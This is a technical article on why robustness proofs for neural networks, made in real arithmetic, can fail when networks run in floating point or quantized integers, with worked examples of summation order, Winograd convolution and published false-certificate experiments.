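# Verifying neural networks as they are executed: real-number proofs, floating point and quantization

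## What a verifier proves and what a computer runs

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has a stated property for every input in some region, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. People most often prove robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. Most verifiers prove this about the network as a function on the real numbers. But computers use numbers of limited precision and round during the calculation, so the program that runs computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

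*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives an example in which some guarantees proved in exact arithmetic fail when the network runs in floating point. The network correctly classifies 98.33% of the test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A verifier that computes in exact fractions, and whose own code has been formally proved correct, certified that for 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, no image within a distance of 0.3 would be read as a different digit. For 24 of those 9,549, Murray found an image within that distance that the network reads as a different digit when it runs in float32, the usual 32-bit number format.

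Murray deliberately altered the weights to add a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect in the output layer. The two steps cancel almost perfectly over the real numbers, but in float32 they leave an error large enough to change some answers.

The proof is correct, and the misread digit does not contradict it, because the theorem is about one function and the misread digit comes from another. Applying the theorem to the second function requires a bound on how far apart the two can be, which the verifier did not compute. The *real-number model* is the network computed with exact real arithmetic. The *deployed network* is the network as a particular program on particular hardware computes it, including rounding. A *certificate* is a verifier's statement that the property holds for a given region, and a *false certificate* is one where the deployed network violates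 the property somewhere in that region.

### The property and the proof

The standard example is a classifier built from ReLU layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant (the bias) to each sum. Every layer except the last then applies the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

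Suppose the network assigns class c to the input x. For any other class j, the *margin* at an input x′ is the score of c minus the score of j. The network is robust at x, for a *perturbation radius* ε, if

margin(x′, j) > 0 for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and every class j other than c.

The distance can be Euclidean, as in Murray's example, or the largest change to any single pixel. Verifiers also handle other properties of the form "if the input lies in this set, the output lies in that set". The margin version is enough to show everything that goes wrong with rounding, because rounding matters exactly when it can push a margin across zero.

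Asked whether a network has a given property, a verifier answers "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the usual definitions of soundness and completeness. A verifier is *sound* if the property holds whenever it answers "true", and *complete* if it answers "true" whenever the property holds. Either is easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and one that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" when it finds none is complete. Anyone who needs a guarantee needs soundness first, because an incomplete verifier only fails to certify some properties that hold.

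Both terms are relative to a model of how the network computes. A verifier can be sound for the real-number model but unsound for the deployed network, as Murray's 24 images show. Szász and colleagues call these two kinds of soundness theoretical and practical, and argue that every leading verifier they know of has only the theoretical kind. Murray identifies a few exceptions and adds a new one.

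How do verifiers cover infinitely many inputs? The methods fall into three broad families.

Bound propagation starts from the range that each input may take, works out the range of each neuron in the first layer, and then does the same for each later layer. If the lower bound on every margin is above zero, the property holds. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron, which discards the relationships between neurons' values. If two neurons both equal x, and x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts their difference anywhere from −1 to 1, although it is always 0. Better versions preserve some of these relationships by keeping bounds that are linear functions of the input. The bounds are still loose, so the method alone is incomplete. The usual solution is branch and bound, which splits the region, or splits a ReLU into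 its two cases, and bounds each piece separately. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner among thirteen tools, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound, mostly on graphics processors.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) optimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A ReLU can be encoded with a variable d that is either 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input a lies between a negative number l and a positive number h, the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ h·d and y ≤ a − l·(1 − d) force the output y to equal max(a, 0). The MILP solver can then search for the smallest margin in the region. If that minimum is positive, it is a proof, and otherwise the minimizing input is a counterexample. MIPVerify, the verifier that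 Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, works this way.

A verifier based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) writes a logical formula that describes a counterexample: an input in the region, the equations of every layer, and a margin at or below zero. An SMT solver then searches for values that satisfy the formula. It picks a side of zero for each ReLU and checks whether the arithmetic constraints can all hold. When they can't, it adds a constraint that stops it from repeating the choices that failed. If the solver proves that no values satisfy the formula, no counterexample exists. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the 2026 competition, follows this design.

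The MILP and SMT methods are complete in theory, but the problem is NP-complete for the most popular architectures and the search may run out of time. All three families of methods normally start from the real-number equations. The competition's organizers, however, check counterexamples by running the network in floating point. Ladner and colleagues note in the rules that the result may not match the real-number behaviour that many verification algorithms assume.

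### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point number is a whole number multiplied by a power of two, with limits on both. In the notation of Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), in *Floating-point arithmetic*, it has the form

M × 2^(e − p + 1), with M between −(2^p − 1) and 2^p − 1.

M is the *significand*, e is the *exponent*, and p, the *precision*, is the number of bits available for the significand. A toy format with p = 3 contains 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75 between 1 and 2, and 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 between 2 and 4. The gap between neighboring numbers doubles at each higher power of two.

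The sum or product of two such numbers usually falls into a gap. The IEEE 754 standard, which most processors follow, requires the basic operations to return what one would get by computing the exact result and then rounding it. By default the rounding goes to the nearest available number, and a tie goes to the neighbour whose significand is even. The relative error of one operation is then at most the *unit roundoff* u = 2^(−p):

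computed(x op y) = (x op y)(1 + δ), where δ lies between −u and u.

This rule fails at both ends of the range. Near zero, the exponent reaches its minimum and the gaps between numbers stop shrinking. The numbers in this region are called *subnormal*. A product that falls among them can have a large relative error or round to zero, though its absolute error stays below a tiny constant. Some runtimes also replace every subnormal result with zero. At the other end, a result can be too large for the format, which is called *overflow*, and in IEEE arithmetic it becomes infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"), which spreads through every later operation that uses it.

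| Format | Exponent bits | Precision p | Unit roundoff u | Smallest subnormal | Smallest normal | Largest finite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 11 | 53 | 2^−53 ≈ 1.1 × 10^−16 | 4.9 × 10^−324 | 2.2 × 10^−308 | 1.8 × 10^308 |
| float32 | 8 | 24 | 2^−24 ≈ 6.0 × 10^−8 | 1.4 × 10^−45 | 1.2 × 10^−38 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 8 | 2^−8 ≈ 0.0039 | 9.2 × 10^−41 (where supported) | 1.2 × 10^−38 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
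| float16 | 5 | 11 | 2^−11 ≈ 0.00049 | 6.0 × 10^−8 | 6.1 × 10^−5 | 65,504 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 4 | 4 | 2^−4 = 0.0625 | 0.00195 | 0.0156 | 448 |

Float32 is the default in PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main machine-learning libraries. Of the two 16-bit formats, bfloat16 keeps the range of float32 but has less precision, while float16 has more precision than bfloat16 but a smaller range. In *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?*, Higham shows how coarse bfloat16 is with the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit in the reals. Added up term by term in bfloat16, the sum stops at 5.0625 after 65 terms, because each further term is too small to change the total. In float32 it stops at about 15.4, after two million terms.

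*FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) introduced the last format in the table, which omits infinities to gain a wider range. Two conventions are in use for handling numbers that are too big for it. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of such formats, records that the input 1000 becomes 448 under one convention and NaN under the other, and that the governing specification permits both. The name of a format therefore does not always determine what a program will compute. Boldo and colleagues complain more broadly that the arithmetic of the specialized machine-learning circuits in modern chips is often documented so unclearly that it becomes very difficult to prove anything about an algorithm running on them.

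Rounding also breaks a law that most people stop thinking about after school, that the grouping of a sum makes no difference. Take 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 in float32. Just above 2^24 = 16,777,216 the available numbers are 2 apart, so 16,777,217 falls exactly halfway between two of them. The tie goes to the even significand, which belongs to 16,777,216, and the 1 disappears:

- (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 = 2^24 − 2^24 = 0
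- (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

In float64 both orders give 1, since 53 bits are enough to hold 16,777,217. The same problem occurs in float64 with 2^53.

If the three terms are the weighted inputs of a neuron, its value is 1 in the real-number model but either 0 or 1 in float32, depending on the summation order. A weight in the next layer can make that difference arbitrarily large. Murray uses a milder form of the same effect by adding a million to a hidden value. Float32 numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so 3.14 becomes 3.125 after the million is added and then subtracted.

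The summation order usually depends on the *execution environment* rather than on a choice by the person who trained the network. The execution environment is everything outside the weights that affects the result, such as the library, the hardware and the batch size. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small float32 image classifier on a single Raspberry Pi and switched only the software component that supplies the code for each layer. The outputs changed on all 1,000 test images, and on average the two versions agreed in about 15 of the 23 stored significand bits. No predicted class changed, which is reassuring about ordinary images, but a certificate covers every input in its region, including any whose margin is so close to zero that a small difference could change the class.

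Rounding can destroy a qualitative property of a function as well as add small errors to its values. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the SoftSign function, x / (1 + |x|), a common substitute for the S-shaped sigmoid functions, which take more computation. In real arithmetic, SoftSign always rises with x. In float32, it falls from 0.9375 at 15 to 0.93749994 at 15.00000286, because the sum in the denominator rounds up slightly. A proof that relies on the function always rising is therefore correct for the real-number model but wrong for the program.

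### Integers with a scale

Many networks on phones and small devices avoid floating point for most of their work. A *quantized network* stores its weights and intermediate values in a few bits, usually as 8-bit integers. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, set out the scheme that TensorFlow Lite adopted. An integer q stands for the real number

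r = S(q − Z).

The *scale* S is the size of one step. The *zero point* Z is the integer that stands for 0, so zero is represented exactly. With S = 0.1 and Z = 10, the integer 13 stands for 0.3 and 14 stands for 0.4, and a value of 0.33 must be rounded to one of them.

To compute a layer, the program subtracts the zero points from the 8-bit weights and inputs, multiplies them in pairs, and adds the products and the bias into a 32-bit integer, the *accumulator*. One step of the accumulator represents the weight scale times the input scale, S1 × S2, but the output has its own scale, S3, so the program multiplies the accumulator by M = S1 × S2 / S3. To do this with integers alone, it stores M as a whole number divided by a power of two. It multiplies by the whole number, then shifts the bits to the right, rounding to the nearest integer. Finally, it adds the output's zero point and clamps the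 result to the range 0 to 255. A ReLU is also a clamp, so it adds no extra work. The stored multiplier only approximates M, and *Post-Training Quantization for Cross-Platform Learned Image Compression* (2022) notes that the approximation improves as the power of two grows.

Rescaling can lose small values. In a neuron with zero points of 0 and M = 1/4, rescaling is a right shift by two bits. If the accumulator holds 1, the real-number result is 0.25 and the integer result is 0. If the next layer multiplies this value by 100, it gets 25 in the real-number model and 0 in the quantized network. The integer result also depends on the kind of shift. An accumulator value of 3 gives 0.75 in the reals, 1 with a rounding shift, and 0 with a plain shift that drops the last bits. A model that reproduces this arithmetic exactly, including the clamps and any overflow, is called *bit-precise*.

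One large advantage of integers is that their addition is exact as long as nothing overflows, so the summation order cannot affect the result. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra checked this for 8-bit versions of two well-known image classifiers, on two ARM processors that ran different code. Every accumulator and final output matched to the last bit on 500 images per model. The exception they identify is an instruction on some Intel-type (x86) processors that first adds pairs of products into a 16-bit number and caps the result at 32,767. Two products of 8-bit numbers can add up to 64,770, and whenever the cap applies, the answer again depends on the processor.

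A quantized network's computation is therefore often easier to specify exactly than a float32 network's. But the quantized network is still a different function from the trained full-precision network, so a certificate for either one does not apply to the other.

### Two places for rounding

The rounding discussed so far happens in the network. The verifier is also a program, and its own arithmetic can introduce rounding errors. Murray rightly insists on keeping these two sources of error apart, because fixing one does not fix the other.

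Suppose the smallest margin in a region is −2^24 − 1 + 2^24 + 0.5. The true value is −0.5, so the real-number model is not robust. A verifier that adds the terms from left to right in float32 loses the −1 to rounding, gets 0.5, and issues a certificate that is wrong about the real-number model it was meant to analyse. A verifier that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up finds that the sum lies between −1.5 and 0.5, and withholds the certificate. Interval methods use this rounding to avoid such errors, but it makes their bounds looser.

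That care does not extend the proof to the deployed network. Verifying in full precision would give a correct theorem about the real-number model, which Murray's 24 images already had. Szász and colleagues say people often mistakenly think full-precision verification would solve the problem.

The two questions are independent, so there are four cases:

| | The proof treats the network as a real-number function | The proof accounts for the network's rounding |
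|---|---|---|
| **The verifier's own rounding is uncontrolled** | No theorem. The certificate can be false even for the real-number model. | No theorem. The claim is about the deployed network, but a miscalculated bound may lie behind it. |
| **The verifier's own rounding is controlled** | A theorem about the real-number model. The deployed network can break it where rounding error exceeds the margin. | A theorem about the deployed network, in the execution environment that the proof describes. |

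MIPVerify belongs in the top left cell because it passes its MILP problem to a commercial solver that works in ordinary float64. Jia and Rinard obtained false certificates from it in 82 of 320 attempts, on networks they had trained to be robust and whose weights they had not tampered with. The opening example belongs in the bottom left cell.

It is not always clear which arithmetic a verifier's guarantee covers. PyRAT's developers describe the tool, which came third in the 2026 competition, as having "floating-point soundness on CPU". This could refer to the verifier's own arithmetic, the network's, or both.

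Even in the bottom right cell, a proof that accounts for one way of computing a convolution may fail for a faster algorithm that computes the same convolution with different intermediate results. Jia and Rinard therefore ask developers of sound verifiers to state explicitly which implementations the results cover.

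## Specifying the computation that will be deployed

The weights and layer equations completely define the real-number model, but not the deployed network. A proof about the deployed program must therefore start with a specification that either fixes each rounding step or explicitly leaves it open.

### The deployed verification problem

Szász and colleagues write f(x; θ) for the real-number model with weights θ, and r(x; θ, E) for what the program computes in the execution environment E. In both cases the output is the list of margins between the class of the original input x* and each other class. The deployed verification problem is to prove that

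z ≥ 0 for every z in r(x′; θ, E) and every representable x′ with ‖x′ − x*‖ ≤ ε.

"Representable" means that the program can receive x′ as an input. This makes the region finite, though rarely small enough to enumerate. If a 784-pixel image has 8-bit pixels and each may change by up to 8 levels, the region can hold 17^784 images. A violation at a real number between two neighboring floating-point numbers no longer matters, because the program cannot receive that number as an input.

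The output r is a set because some environments can return different results for the same input. On a graphics processor (GPU), for instance, parallel threads may add their partial sums in whatever order they finish. Szász and colleagues ignore how often each result occurs, so the set includes every result with a probability above zero, and the certificate has to cover them all. The earlier float32 sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 can be computed in three orders, which give 0, 1 and 1, so the output is the set {0, 1}. The claim that the sum is at least ½ is then false, even on a machine that almost always returns 1.

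A specification can state which summation orders are allowed. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) writes an order as a sequence of pairs. Each pair (i, j) replaces the i-th and j-th entries in the list of terms with their rounded sum, which goes at the front of the list. Repeating the pair (1, 2) adds the terms from left to right. Using (1, 3) and then (1, 2) adds the first and third terms first, so the two large terms cancel before the remaining term is added. Listing every order quickly becomes impractical, since ten terms already have 34,459,425 different groupings.

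The specification must also say whether a tie satisfies the property. If the property is z ≥ 0, a margin z that is slightly negative in the real-number model can round to zero, so the property holds for the deployed network although it fails in the real-number model. Rounding can also make a true property false. When classes tie, the predicted class depends on how the code picks a maximum (NumPy, the standard Python array library, returns the first of the tied classes). Requiring z > 0 is safer, since every tie then counts as a failure.

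### The implementation gap

The model file alone does not specify E. Most verifiers read the network from a file in the ONNX format (Open Neural Network Exchange), and the property from a second file that refers to it. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) use the term "implementation gap" for the difference between the ONNX network and the program that runs. Developers convert their networks to ONNX largely by hand, without a proof that the conversion is correct, and there is no translation back. Most publications in the field nevertheless assume that a guarantee about the ONNX network also holds for the original.

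An ONNX file defines a network only loosely, because ONNX has no formal semantics. When Cordeiro and colleagues looked up its convolution operator in September 2024, the documentation described the computation in one sentence, without a formula. For other operators, it refers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow. The format also does not record the order of operations. As a result, two programs can both be fair implementations of the same file and still give different results on the same input. An ONNX working group has set out to define a profile of the format for safety-related systems, but Cordeiro and colleagues described it as "still embryonic" in early 2025.

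The paper considers two solutions acceptable: verifying the actual program, or proving that guarantees about the idealized network carry over to its implementations. Its long-term proposal is a single programming language that can express the network, the property and the arithmetic together. This would remove the gap between the idealized network and its implementation by construction, but machine-learning engineers would have to leave the tools they use now, and no existing verifier has all the features the paper lists.

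For small networks, the program itself can serve as the specification. Manino and colleagues write each network as a self-contained C file, including the libraries it needs, which matter because the C standard leaves the rounding of functions such as the exponential to the implementation. They tried two libraries for these functions. MUSL guarantees only small errors for most of them. CORE-MATH rounds correctly and has formally verified algorithms, but it lacks a square root, and its sine and cosine use 128-bit arithmetic that most software verifiers don't support. A ReLU classifier avoids these library problems because it needs only multiplication, addition and comparison.

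### What has to be fixed

The specification should cover the weights the program uses, which may differ from the trained ones. Converting the trained weights to a smaller format rounds them. Less visibly, a runtime can change weights when it merges layers to save time. If a convolution is followed by scaling by a factor s, the runtime can replace each weight w with s × w and drop the scaling step. The two versions are equal in real arithmetic, but each new weight is a rounded product.

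**Accumulator precision.** The products may be in one format and their running total in another. *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives the float16 example 0.5 + 512 + 512.5. Adding from the left gives 1025, and adding from the right gives 1024. With a float32 accumulator, both orders give 1025. In most formats, the matrix units in recent GPUs instead align several terms to a common exponent, cut off the low bits and add them all at once. The number of terms depends on the hardware.

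Many processors have a **fused multiply-add** instruction, which computes a × b + c with one rounding instead of two. For example, suppose a and b are both 1 + 2^−12 and c is −(1 + 2^−11), in float32. Separate rounding drops the product's 2^−24 term and gives 0, while the fused instruction returns 2^−24. Murray rules out the fused instruction by specifying an execution in which every operation is "individually rounded to nearest".

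**Convolution algorithm.** The direct method multiplies the filter by each patch of the input and sums the products. Libraries usually rearrange this into a matrix product. The Winograd method uses fewer multiplications by first combining the filter values with each other and the inputs with each other. For a three-value filter (g0, g1, g2), the smallest version computes (g0 + g1 + g2)/2 and (g0 − g1 + g2)/2. For the filter (2^24, 1, 0) and inputs (0, 1, 0), the direct method returns the correct answer, 1. In float32, Winograd subtracts 8,388,607.5 from 8,388,608 and returns 0.5, because 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24.

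Batch size can affect a network's output because libraries often use a different routine, and so a different summation order, when they process several inputs together. Szász and colleagues deliberately built a network that is sensitive to such differences. In PyTorch on a GPU, it classified 0.11% of the test images correctly when they were processed one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

**Subnormals.** A runtime that flushes subnormal results to zero may treat subnormal operands as zero too. Murray tested TensorFlow by comparing the results of single multiplications and additions with an independent calculation. Its float16 arithmetic followed the standard, but its float32 and float64 arithmetic flushed subnormals to zero. Murray found no supported way to turn this off, and so ran the experiments on another platform. The error is tiny, at most 2^−126 per operation in float32, compared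 with 2^−150 when the runtime keeps subnormals. But flushing breaks a rule that proofs may rely on, that a − b is zero only when a equals b. If two scores are 1.5 × 2^−126 and 2^−126, their difference is subnormal, so the computed margin is 0 although the scores differ.

### How much real platforms differ

The examples above use extreme numbers, but the outputs of ordinary image classifiers also vary across hardware. In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) ran the same trained models on the same inputs, with the same version of TensorFlow, on 75 hardware configurations. They got up to 26 different outputs for one fixed model and input.

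On the 64 configurations without a GPU, each machine reproduced its own outputs, but the models produced between 3 and 16 different outputs across machines. The main cause was the width of the processor's vector instructions, which work on several numbers at once and so determine how a sum is grouped. The number of cores also mattered. Nine processor types gave five different outputs with two cores but three with sixteen, because each core's share of the work had become too small for the widest instructions. Renting a larger cloud machine of the same type can therefore change the function that the network computes.

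Results varied more on GPUs. No two GPUs gave the same results, and 39 of 99 outputs changed from run to run on the same GPU. Schlögl and colleagues traced this to the choice of convolution algorithm. Before the first input, the library times each algorithm once on random data and keeps the fastest for each layer, so a momentary load on the machine can change which one it picks. In 33 runs on one GPU, they saw six combinations of algorithms and four different outputs. Higher precision helped only partly. Across CPUs, one model gave nine different outputs in float32 and four in float64.

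These differences rarely change the predicted class of a natural image, but they can change it for an image chosen to lie near a decision boundary. Schlögl and colleagues show an image that two Intel processors label "Shirt" and an AMD processor labels "Coat", with confidences within about 0.0000001 of 0.5. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) construct such inputs by amplifying the small differences between the libraries that compute the matrix products.

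The same input on the same machine can be assigned a different class from one run to the next. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) demonstrates this by running other workloads on the same GPU, chosen to bias the order in which its threads finish. Inputs close to the decision boundary were the most vulnerable, and measurements that did not account for the effect overestimated robustness by up to 4.6%. The study covered linear classifiers and graph networks. Graph networks process data such as citation links and rely heavily on sums whose order can vary, so the figure may not transfer to image classifiers.

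### Recovering a summation order by testing

Libraries seldom document their summation orders, and the source code of closed libraries is not available to check. Xie and colleagues built a tool, FPRev, that recovers the order without the source code. It relies on the absorption of small terms, the same effect that makes the result depend on the order.

If a routine adds n numbers that are all 1 except for a huge value M (such as 2^127 in float32) in position i and −M in position j, any 1 that joins M or −M before they cancel is rounded away. The output is therefore the number of 1s that join the sum after M and −M cancel, and n minus the output is the number of terms in the smallest partial sum that includes both positions.

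Four terms a, b, c and d are enough to tell left-to-right addition from addition in pairs:

| Positions of M and −M | Output of ((a + b) + c) + d | Output of (a + b) + (c + d) |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 2 | 2 |
| a and c | 1 | 0 |
| a and d | 0 | 0 |
| b and c | 1 | 0 |
| b and d | 0 | 0 |
| c and d | 0 | 2 |

In the right-hand column, a and b are first combined in a group of two, c and d in another group of two, and every other pair only in the full group of four, so the grouping must be (a + b) + (c + d). The basic method tests all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. FPRev skips tests whose results it can infer, and it also handles the matrix units that add several terms at once.

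Xie and colleagues used it on three CPUs and three GPUs. NumPy's summation had the same order on all the CPUs, and PyTorch's had the same order on all the GPUs. The order differed across machines for operations that go through a vendor's linear algebra library, including matrix multiplication, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation.

The method assumes that the order is fixed and does not depend on the values, so it does not cover routines whose threads race each other. If a library picks its algorithm at run time, the result holds only for the algorithm that ran during the test. The order can also change with n, so the test has to cover every layer size in the network.

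### Removing the variation, and what it costs

The alternative is to choose kernels (the routines that a GPU runs for each operation) that always add numbers in the same order. *CertiSum* (2026), a system for reproducible training, distinguishes degrees of reproducibility. A repeatable order makes one setup give the same result on every run. A batch-invariant kernel keeps the same order whatever the batch size. Two such kernels from different vendors can still give different results, because each may have fixed a different order. Only exact accumulation removes the dependence on order. It uses an accumulator wide enough to hold the sum without rounding, then rounds once at the end, so every order gives the same result. Xie and colleagues described order-independent methods as highly inefficient and rare in industry.

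*Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) measures how much longer sums take when the order of addition is repeatable. To add about four million float64 numbers on two Nvidia GPUs, deterministic routines took between 0.2% and 7.8% longer than the fastest nondeterministic one. On an AMD GPU, a deterministic routine was the fastest. These results suggest there is little reason to accept variation in plain sums.

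Determinism slows other operations far more. PyTorch's index_add, which adds rows of a table into positions given by a list, took 161 microseconds on an Nvidia H100 in its deterministic version and 12.8 in its nondeterministic version. A small graph network that uses index_add took 3.92 milliseconds per input with the deterministic version, compared with 2.17 without it. The same network took 0.066 milliseconds on a Groq chip, which has no variation to remove because it schedules every step in advance. Several of the researchers worked for a Groq company. The software switches were also unreliable. PyTorch returned an error when the researchers requested the deterministic version of a related operation, even though the documentation listed it.

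A setting that enforces deterministic operations, even when it works, makes results repeatable on only one machine. TensorFlow's option takes the first available convolution algorithm instead of the fastest, but Schlögl and colleagues point out that different GPUs offer different algorithms. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, object to enforcing determinism because it gives up mature vendor libraries and requires engineers to redesign parallel sums by hand. Their system checks whether a cloud provider ran the agreed model, and accepts any output within a tolerance for each operation. They set the tolerances from measurements on four types of GPU, where the deviations in transformer models were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case bounds. A measured tolerance works well for catching a provider who swaps models, but it can't support a certificate, which has to hold for inputs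 that nobody measured. Their practice of recording the device type, kernel versions and number formats with each result is still worth copying.

### An example specification

Suppose a small digit classifier will run on a Raspberry Pi 5 as a C program with no machine-learning library. The specification below fixes everything that affects its rounding. The program assigns class c to the original image x*.

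| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Input | 784 pixels, each an integer k from 0 to 255; the program computes k / 255 in float32 |
| Region | All images in which each pixel differs from the same pixel of x* by at most 8 levels |
| Layers | 784 inputs to 32 neurons with ReLU, then 32 to 10 scores without ReLU |
| Weights and biases | The float32 values in one file, identified by its SHA-256 hash; no merging or conversion after loading |
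| Arithmetic | Float32 for every product and running total; each operation rounded separately to nearest, ties to even; no fused multiply-add |
| Summation order | Start from the bias, then add the products one at a time in index order |
| Subnormals | Kept; the program checks at startup that flushing is off |
| Execution | One image at a time, one thread, on a Cortex-A76 core |
| Compiler | GCC 14.2 with -O2 and -ffp-contract=off, without -ffast-math; hash of the compiled program recorded |
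| Property | For every image in the region, all ten scores are finite and the score of c is strictly greater than each of the others |

The compiler row is needed because GCC may otherwise merge a multiplication and an addition into one fused instruction, and -ffast-math would allow it to reorder sums. Stating the region in whole pixel levels avoids ambiguity about how to round ε, and the strict inequality determines how ties are treated.

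Several rows are claims about the machine, and a developer can test them. Murray's comparison of single operations against an independent calculation checks the arithmetic and the handling of subnormals. The FPRev method checks the order of addition. To use it here, the developer sets the inputs to 1 and places the large values among the weights and the bias. The method needs one series of tests for the 785 terms of a first-layer neuron and another for the 33 terms of an output score.

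If the same classifier had to run on a GPU through a vendor's library, the developer would have to enter "any order" in the row on summation order, and list whatever accumulator formats and fused operations the library might use. Each input would then have a set of possible outputs, and the verifier would have to prove the property for all of them. Szász and colleagues expect this to take a prohibitive amount of computation without strong assumptions about the environment. If a single order is known, a verifier that computes interval bounds can follow it.

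## Testing real-number certificates on ordinarily trained networks

Rounding can make a network's real-number certificates false even when nobody has tampered with its weights. Researchers have found false certificates for ordinarily trained networks, but only by choosing the image or the radius so that the network is barely robust. A search limited to ordinary test images and standard radii found none.

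### Why borderline images exist

Jia and Rinard prove that almost every network has images at which it is robust by an arbitrarily small margin. For a class t, define

f(x) = the smallest margin of class t over its closest competitor, among all images within ε of x.

If the network is a continuous function, so is f. It is positive at any image that the network robustly assigns to class t and negative at any image that the network assigns to another class. On the straight line between one image of each kind, f takes every value between its values at the two images. So for any E > 0, there is an image x0 with 0 < f(x0) < E.

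A complete verifier has to certify x0, which Jia and Rinard call *quasi-safe*. They call x1, the image with the smallest margin in x0's region, *quasi-adversarial*.

The argument applies to any continuous network that robustly recognizes class t somewhere and doesn't assign every input to t, so better training can't remove the borderline. But it doesn't show that any certificate is false. For that, the rounding error has to push the margin at x1, or at an image close to it, below zero, and the images have to be representable in float32. Whether this happens has to be tested by experiment.

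### Jia and Rinard's search

The search starts from a test image that the verifier certifies and dims it by multiplying every pixel by a factor α between 0 and 1. A binary search over α looks for the point where the verifier stops certifying the image. It aims for an α at which the image is certified and a second value, less than 10^−7 lower, at which it is not. Float32 numbers just below 1 are 6 × 10^−8 apart, so there is little room to narrow the gap. The image dimmed by α is x0.

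To find x1, Jia and Rinard have the verifier check a stronger property, that every margin in the region exceeds some number τ. A second binary search finds one τ for which the verifier proves this and another, less than 10^−7 higher, for which it returns a counterexample. That counterexample has almost the smallest margin in the region, so they use it as x1.

The last step perturbs x1 by amounts on the scale of rounding errors. The program adds random amounts of up to 2 × 10^−7 to a small patch of pixels (usually 4 by 4), moves the image back into the region if necessary, and runs the actual implementation. It keeps the change if the computed margin falls. It goes over the whole image up to 1,000 times.

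Over the real numbers, such small changes barely move the margin. In float32, they change the rounding of many intermediate sums, so each attempt is something like a new draw of the rounding error. Jia and Rinard checked this by changing a single pixel by at most 10^−6. The scores varied irregularly, even though the real-number model was linear over that range because no ReLU switched between active and inactive.

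Near 10, adjacent float32 numbers are about 9.5 × 10^−7 apart. If two scores near 10 have a true margin of 10^−7, the computed margin must be either zero or at least 9.5 × 10^−7 in size, with either sign.

### What the search found

Jia and Rinard trained two small convolutional networks to resist attacks, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. MIPVerify proved 94.63% of the MNIST test images robust when each pixel may change by up to 0.1, and 44.73% of the CIFAR-10 images when each pixel may change by up to 2/255. Jia and Rinard then drew 32 certified images from each dataset and ran the search on each image against five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch. They found a false certificate in 82 of the 320 cases.

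| Convolution implementation | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication (Nvidia's cuDNN library) | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd (cuDNN) | 7 | 25 |
| **All five** | **16 of 160** | **66 of 160** |

The Winograd method, which rounds more than the others, accounts for 32 of the 82.

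Every x0 was chosen to be borderline, so the figure of 82 in 320 does not estimate how often certificates fail in ordinary use. The true rate for borderline images could be higher, since the search often failed for lack of computing time. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the implementation gave x1 a margin below 8.3 × 10^−7, and in 18 of those the implementation misclassified x1 before any perturbation. Jia and Rinard attribute the failures to solver timeouts, which left x1 too far from the boundary, and to differences between the verifier's arithmetic and the implementation's. The largest starting margin at which the search succeeded was 3.2 × 10^−4.

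Some of the 82 certificates may have been false for the real-number model as well. Jia and Rinard allow 3 × 10^−6 for the solver's errors when they set up the search for τ, which is larger than many of the margins.

Szász and colleagues object that the attack works only if the verifier and the network use different precisions. That is true of this experiment, but it is common for the network to run in float32 and the solver in float64.

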